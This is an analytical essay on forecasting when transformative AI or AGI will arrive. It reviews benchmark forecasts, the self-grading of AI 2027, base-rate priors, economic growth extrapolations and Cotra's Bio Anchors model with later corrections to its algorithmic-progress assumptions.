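The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the top score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents had much less progress left to predict. Respondents were clearly too optimistic about only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified.

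The respondents did worse on questions about events outside the tests. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was several months old. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19 billion. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical and biological weapons, and 65% for autonomous models. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' Brier score was therefore 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, though this is based on only three questions.

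Experts continued to underestimate AI progress in later surveys. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

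The result is less dramatic when counted in problems solved. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% meant solving two and 33% meant solving five. The leading models had already solved three different problems between them when the experts made their forecasts. A quarter of the superforecasters had also expected rapid progress, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

A survey in spring 2026 asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published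 a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both medians could still prove too high if no better result appeared by the end of the year, but most of the progress forecasters expected in eight months had come in under three weeks.

*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports a similar result for one forecaster's predictions. In January, the forecaster listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and five with about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had managed two or three of the easier tasks, including a perfect score at the mathematics olympiad, and arguably one of the harder ones, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for a hundred guests. The forecaster judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. But if the probabilities were right,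 AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so the final count could still match them well. The forecaster also scored their own predictions, with help from AI models.

The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, most of them about the following twelve months. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate can't show whether the forecasters expect too much or too little, because they choose which events to predict.

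### Grading *AI 2027*

Detailed scenarios have more often overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over all programming early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026. One of his co-authors writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier scenario could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of those years. That is some reason to take the new scenario seriously, though a forecaster whose first scenario had gone badly would have been less likely to attract attention for a second.

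Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. Across the measures it graded, overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion, but in October instead of June.

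The biggest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that most of this shortfall came from revising the starting point. The graders now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario.

The project converts this pace into dates by stretching the rest of the scenario. When *AI 2027* came out, the beginning and end of 2027 were about 21 and 33 months away. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so that year's events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which shifts the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

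The 65% figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the project averaged within each category before combining the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. There is a good case for the project's choice, because its authors are much less sure about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much companies will buy.

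*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace higher, at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo now works with about 75%. But the update leaves out the old predictions about computing power and about benchmarks in mid-2025, when progress on SWE-Bench Verified had been slow, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. Some events due by mid-2026 had not happened. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario predicted.

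The project graded itself, so another group might have scored the vaguer predictions differently. It did disclose unflattering details, including an error in a graph it had originally published. Progress in the length of programming tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was 66% as fast as in that graph but 104% as fast as in a corrected version.

The authors themselves also predicted later dates than their scenario did. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could do all the programming at an AI company was 2030, three years later than in *AI 2027*. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the 2028 date from the project's model at the time. The authors moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines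 Update* (2026).

Another prominent scenario, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has had mixed results. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum marked his prediction of a lasting American lead in algorithms as wrong, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It marked his prediction of AGI by 2027 as still open.

### Does benchmark accuracy carry over to dates?

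Early researchers expected human-level AI too soon, while most forecasters in recent years have underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests. The same person can make both mistakes, because AI can master a test and still be unable to do many other things. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, when computers still could not do most jobs.

There is little sign so far that more accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about when advanced AI will arrive, so their accuracy gives us little help in choosing between timelines. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, including those from AI. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, since a person can expect AGI soon and think it will be safe, and the accuracy scores included questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons.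 Epoch AI made a more direct comparison among people who made forecasts for 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People with very different timelines can make similar forecasts about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmark scores track progress towards AGI. Suppose that two such forecasters both see a 70% chance that AI will pass a certain coding test this year. If it does, the Bayes factor between their views is 1, so the result doesn't favor either view. In practice, people with earlier timelines tended to predict higher scores, so the results are some evidence about timelines, but weaker evidence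 than the size of the surprises suggests.

Anyone who expected AGI late because they thought models would struggle with these tests, or because they assumed slow technical progress, should now expect it sooner. The biological anchors forecast, for example, badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, according to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But someone who always expected models to do well on tests and poorly at real jobs has much less reason to change their mind. Planned Obsolescence also does not automatically raise the probability of more extreme milestones because the first ones came early. The milestone tasks had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

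Performance on messy work would be better evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by putting AI in charge of a real café and shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Revenue is another possible measure. In 2025 it grew much faster than even a group with mostly short timelines expected. That is evidence against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's claim that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

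One question from the 2022 tournament comes closer to testing the predicted dates for AGI. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). Eight years without AGI would therefore barely help anyone decide which group to believe.

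## Can a date be estimated from base rates alone?

Accuracy on short-range questions is weak evidence of whose AGI date to trust, so some forecasters have tried to estimate the date without judging current systems. They take an outside view, starting from how often ambitious research succeeds or how the world economy has grown over thousands of years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving by a certain date. His definition of AGI is demanding, since the software must be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

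### Counting failed years

The simplest approach treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem when he asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He began by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a project that has failed $n$ times and never succeeded, his rule of succession gives a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success on the next attempt.

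For AI, this rule starts out absurdly optimistic. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time, since monthly trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability $f$, which he chooses by looking at comparable achievements. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

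$$\frac{1}{n + 1/f}$$

If $f$ is 1/100, for example, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 after fifty failed years and to 1/200 after a hundred. To find the chance of success within the next $k$ years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{k}{n + k - 1 + 1/f}$$

The years 1956 to 2025 count as 70 failed trials, assuming that AGI did not exist by the end of 2025. With $f$ at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 to 2035 is 10 ÷ (70 + 10 − 1 + 300), or about 2.6%. The table compares this result with those for other values of $f$.

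| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years, 1956–1965 | Chance in 2026–2035, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower Laplace's forecast but barely change the one that starts at 1/300, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries wouldn't be surprised that it hasn't arrived yet. This weakens a common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long without success. The failures are evidence against very high probabilities, but a forecaster who gives a very low probability must be relying mostly on a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

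The formula also determines how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. Davidson can adjust this by changing what he calls the number of virtual successes, which is 1 in the formula above. A value of 10 would mean much more confidence in the initial estimate, so a hundred failed years would lower a yearly chance of 1/100 only to 1/110. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and at $f$ = 1/300 his forecast for 2036 varies by less than one percentage point across that range.

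An obvious objection is that the chance of success cannot have been the same every year, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957, when so many necessary steps remained. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first century at about 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It changed so little because he made no assumption about how many achievements were still missing. Knowing that number could change the forecast much more. If we knew that three were missing and applied Laplace's rule to each, a 20% chance by 2036 would become 0.8%.

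### Choosing what counts as similar

Most of the work goes into choosing $f$. Davidson uses four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
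| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, with more weight on periods of fast technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Each year, mathematicians resolve about one in 170 of those still open | About 1/170 |

He settles on 1/300 based on these four arguments, with a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, though he considers all four fairly weak. The class he finds most informative includes only successes, so it leaves out fields that pursued a goal for a century and never reached it. He tries to correct for this in the conservative figure. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI.

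People who agree on a reference class can still reach very different probabilities. The conservative and optimistic figures in the first row give 2.6% and 7.8% for 2026–2035. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, counts the choice of reference classes among the method's most important parts. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, and the time between conceiving an invention and building it, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He did not calculate the values of $f$ these would give.

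A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. This gives us a useful check on the prior. Suppose ten such projects have each failed for 70 years. If each has a 2.6% chance of success per decade, we should expect about one success every forty years, which seems believable. With the 12% from Laplace's rule, we should expect more than one per decade.

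A more hostile commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that the method is useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. This seems too harsh, because the first-trial probability, $f$, can be put in a more natural form. Setting $f$ at 1/300 is equivalent to giving AGI, as of 1956, a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within about three centuries. People can reasonably argue about those odds, though the reference classes do little to settle the argument.

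The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone could argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only about 0.2%. Davidson instead weights each year by economic growth, since a year in the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. The years before 1956 then count as about 220 trials, and the chance at $f$ = 1/300 is 2.7%, compared with 4.2% when he starts in 1956.

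### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years may be the wrong unit even after 1956, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as a trial. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. But AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers.

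At that rate, each calendar year contains as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years without success up to 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more trials. With $f$ at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (159 + 40 − 1 + 300), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the 300 in the formula stays the same, so the probability rises.

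Trials can also be increases in computation. If each 1% rise in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system is a trial, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 is 15%. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest training run to grow from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Part of the increase in his estimate, though, comes from giving half the weight to versions that start counting trials only when AI projects had roughly the computation that a brain would need, which ignore most of the earlier failures.

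Davidson's overall forecast combines the three ways of counting, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from any version that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020. The result, published in March 2021, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Other inputs he finds plausible give chances from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

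The 8% chance of AGI by 2036 assumes that there was no AGI by the end of 2020. If there was still none by the end of 2025, the same calculation gives 4.6%. Much of the fall is due to having eleven years left instead of sixteen.

### Extrapolating economic growth

Another approach is to ask when the next change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution is due. Hanson (2000) modelled two million years of world output as a combination of three exponential growth modes, roughly hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode can begin so small that nobody would notice it for a long time. For example, suppose one part of an economy produces 1,000 units and doubles every century, while another produces 1 unit and doubles every decade. The second part overtakes the first after about 110 years, and the whole economy then seems to have sped up.

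Three modes fit the data with an average error of less than 2%. Hanson extended the pattern to a possible next mode in which the economy would double in days. He thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of ever-faster modes, because output would then become infinite in finite time.

A later model turns this history into dates using the number of times the economy doubled between one transition and the next. In Epoch AI's comparison of timeline models, the model gives AGI an 8% chance by 2050 and 21% by 2100. But three modes have only two transitions between them, which is very little data for estimating a waiting time. The forecaster must also assume that AI will cause the next transition, or follow soon after it.

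Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate modes with continuous acceleration. At the core of his model is an equation for the growth rate of world output, $y$:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

The economy grows at the constant rate $s$ if $B$ is zero, and grows faster as it gets larger if $B$ is positive. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long as the one before.

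World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this pattern, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, and the one after that 6. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks and uses the whole history of world output. It gives a median date of 2047 for this explosion and a chance of about 1 in $10^{69}$ that it never happens.

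Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, which is physically impossible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. Output might greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something the economy depends on. So even on his reading, 2047 is not a forecast of when AI will arrive.

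This kind of curve has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve stopped fitting within about a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

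The ancient data are also weak. The economist Brad De Long, whose figures Hanson used for most of his series, estimated early output from population by assuming that consumption per person had stayed roughly constant. His population figures for the time before 10,000 BC came from a single source that was already forty years old. A close fit to these numbers partly reflects the assumptions that produced them.

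Roodman's model may even fit the data suspiciously well. He reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth should fall in that range. This may be because the estimates of ancient output are much smoother than the real history was.

The most damaging criticism is about why growth accelerated. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that in the most plausible economic models new ideas become harder to find, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop accelerated growth until richer societies stopped having larger families, so these models are consistent with the lack of any acceleration since 1880. AI might restore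 the loop if it could do the work of additional people. But the date of the explosion would then depend on when such AI arrived, which is what the growth curve was supposed to predict.

### Using a base rate

Davidson's approach is the more useful of the two for estimating when AI will arrive, because it at least concerns a research project rather than the whole economy. But it has no track record. Davidson suggested testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future work.

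Its main weakness is the evidence it leaves out. The person in isolation would not know that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, or that it still struggled to run a shop. In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring the state of the technology made his near-term probabilities too high, because existing systems were clearly far from AGI. Someone who thinks today's systems are close would conclude that ignoring it makes such probabilities too low.

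The base rate is therefore best used as a prior. Suppose a forecaster decides that everything known about current AI is ten times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 than if it won't. This Bayes factor of 10 raises the three priors of 2.6%, 5.6% and 12% to 21%, 37% and 58%, so the choice of reference class still matters a great deal, even after fairly strong evidence. But starting from a base rate makes forecasters say how strong they think their evidence is. Anyone who accepts the 2.6% prior and thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2035 needs evidence with a Bayes factor of at least 37.

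## Can a date be estimated from computing power?

A base rate leaves out everything people know about how developers build AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on one such fact, that AI had improved largely because developers trained their models with more and more computation. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would together change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People usually call the forecast Bio Anchors because Cotra estimated how much computation would be enough by comparing AI training with brains and evolution.

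Cotra's method estimates how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. It then compares that number with how many a developer could afford in a given year. Cotra warned that many of her estimates were "very much in flux".

### How much computation is enough?

Nobody knows how much computation a transformative model needs. The human brain is a working general intelligence, so Cotra used the computation that went into producing one as a guide. As Epoch AI explains in an illustrated guide to her report, that could mean, for example, everything one brain computes between birth and the age of 32, or everything all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra used six of these comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

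| Anchor | What the requirement is based on | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A model with the brain's processing power that gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
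| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, and then estimated how much experience it would need:

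$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{FLOP per second} \times \text{number of lessons} \times \text{seconds per lesson}$$

Cotra called the length of a lesson the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A darts player finds out within seconds whether a new grip helps, while someone learning to run a company may wait a year to see whether a decision was good. If a model needs the same number of lessons in either case, year-long lessons require about a million times as much computation as 30-second ones. Cotra considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

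The other anchors involve guesswork too. For evolution, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, the raw calculation gave about $10^{27}$ FLOP. She raised this partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that the raw figure implied a substantial chance that a model trained on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative. With the uncertainty within each anchor included, the estimates run from $10^{24}$ to $10^{52}$ FLOP, a range of 28 orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI.

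### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra projected the supply of computation from three trends. She expected its price to halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

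Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. On Cotra's assumptions, it would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year after 2025. Combining this projection with the weighted anchors gave her an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the near-term figures were probably too high, because obstacles such as regulation could slow progress, and the later ones too low, because researchers would find other routes. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

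A simplified case shows how the dates come about. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Suppose a transformative model needs $10^{35}$, close to the medium-horizon anchor. The gap is then 12 orders of magnitude, and

$$\text{years to close the gap} = \frac{12}{\log_{10}(\text{growth per year})}$$

If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years (12 ÷ 0.556), which gives a date of 2042. At a factor of 10.7 a year, it takes about 12 years, which gives 2032. At Cotra's 2.4 to 2.6, it takes 28 to 32 years, which gives a date close to her median.

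Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The medians of the short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach them nine years apart, in 2036 and 2045, while growth of 10.7 times a year would reach them about five years apart, in 2029 and 2034. The faster rate would have reached the lifetime anchor's median by about 2025. No change on the scale of the industrial revolution followed, so that anchor now looks too low, as Cotra suspected.

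### Letting AI speed up AI research

Cotra's model leaves out AI's contribution to AI research. Davidson, who also devised the base-rate method that starts from 1956, added it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his model, AI can do a growing share of people's work as effective compute rises, including research on chips and algorithms. Progress then speeds up because AI does part of this research and because investors fund larger training runs once they see what AI can earn.

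Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that increase would take four years. If AI's help doubled the pace of progress from the halfway point, it would take three. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's full simulation also gives about three years for AI to go from doing 20% of jobs to 100%, weighted by economic value, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

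This feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, but the size of the effect depends on some optimistic simplifications. For example, Davidson assumed no delay between training a new AI system and putting it to work, which probably makes the last stage too fast.

### Why the forecast was too late

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against growth figures that Epoch AI had since collected. The blogger Scott Alexander also applied the results to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The table shows yearly growth.

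| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive given how fast companies have built data centres since. They did not foresee that developers would also train models for longer, but their main error was in algorithmic progress. In the simplified case, correcting that alone cuts the wait from 22 years to 13, and correcting physical computation as well removes only about one more year.

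Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because AlexNet's task was narrow and many researchers could work on it directly, while a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once.

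That adjustment went in the wrong direction, but even if Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the simplified case would still take 18 years. The larger problem, as Alexander explains, was the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, one where researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones.

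Alexander says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own calculation changed both the growth figures and the compute requirement. The new growth figures alone moved the date for AI that could do every job from about 2040 to late 2034. For the requirement, Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated from Davidson's curve that full automation would need $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP of effective compute, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's $10^{36}$. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030.

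About half of the shift therefore came from a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox had some evidence for it, including tests in which AI agents matched human researchers given about four hours, but he admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His most cautious scenario, which also assumes slower growth and a longer tail of difficult tasks, gives a date around 2035. The correction to algorithmic progress is well supported, but it is not enough on its own to give a date of 2030.

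### The critics

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote part of the essay as an imaginary argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had forecast AI from a chart of computing power long before Cotra did. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was about assumptions Cotra had not made. On his blog, Cold Takes, he emphasised the more modest conclusion that even the model's very high requirements would probably become affordable this century.

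Alexander thinks the new approach had not appeared by 2026. Progress sped up around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he considers this too small a change to count as the new approach, though someone could reasonably disagree. If current methods stall before AI becomes transformative, Yudkowsky will have been right that transformative AI requires a different approach.

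Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first. Most forecasters have since moved towards his view on the date, but the reason was rapid progress in existing methods, not the discovery of better ones.

Yudkowsky's most serious complaint is that a forecaster can get almost any date out of Cotra's model. Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, recalls going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably starting from an intuition and looking for inputs to match. Kokotajlo says that working through the model changed his intuitions. Either is possible, and an outsider can't tell which happened. But to use the spreadsheet,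 Kokotajlo and Cotra had to state which inputs they disagreed about, and data has since settled one of those disagreements.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips becoming more powerful for their price, will continue. If it continues for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford even an absurdly large amount of computing power. He was partly right, because the forecast's range for the computing power required is so wide that the probability for a given year depends mainly on how far the supply has risen by then. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) also points out that this range covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. However, hardware prices turned out to be one of Cotra's better estimates. Nostalgebraist's criticism was more accurate when he noted,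 almost in passing, how little work had gone into her forecast for algorithms.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also objected that she used single values rather than ranges for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the simplified case, a forecaster who thinks growth of 3.6 and 10.7 times a year are equally likely should give even odds to 2032 and 2042. A forecaster who uses only the lower figure would consider 2032 very unlikely. Cotra's model had this problem, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that most forecasters now consider likely. Hobbhahn's own median was 2036, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

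### How fast are algorithms improving?

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than spending or chip prices, because researchers must compare how much computation different generations of models need for the same result, and the answer depends on the result they choose. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report uses the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold improvement per year, it would be worth 243 over those five years.

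Other estimates are even higher, at about 6 times a year, and 16 to 60 times a year on another measure. The table shows what each estimate would mean if physical computation grows 3.6 times a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Date for 12 orders of magnitude from 2020 | Time for 5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 times | 2032 | 4.8 years |
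| 6 times | 22 times | 2029 | 3.7 years |
| 16 times | 58 times | late 2026 | 2.8 years |
| 60 times | 216 times | early 2025 | 2.1 years |

The difference between 3 and 6 moves the date by about three years if we count from 2020, or by a year if only five orders of magnitude remain.

The highest estimate would have closed the whole gap by early 2025. Anyone who accepts it must therefore think either that a transformative model needs far more than $10^{35}$ FLOP or that the estimate measures something other than progress at the frontier. The second explanation is quite plausible, because matching a result with less compute is usually easier once someone else has shown how to achieve it. In either case, a forecaster can't put a faster rate into the model and leave everything else unchanged. Faster progress since 2020 also means that today's systems have already closed more of the gap.

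Algorithmic progress may not work as a simple multiplier. An improvement that halves the computation needed for one generation of models could save much less in the next, or help only with some kinds of task.

### Has anyone tested the corrected date?

Cotra's framework has held up better than most critics expected. AI improved mainly through larger training runs and better algorithms, and those inputs grew steadily enough to measure and extrapolate. But this doesn't show whether $10^{32}$ or $10^{35}$ FLOP is enough for transformative AI.

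Crox's date of 2030 also has no track record, because he chose the new inputs after seeing the data. Alexander observes that it matches current opinion, but this is weak support, since many who hold that opinion formed it from the same trends, and some, like Kokotajlo, from Cotra's model. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now give central estimates in the 2030s, and recommend that independent groups examine these models as critically as others examine climate models.

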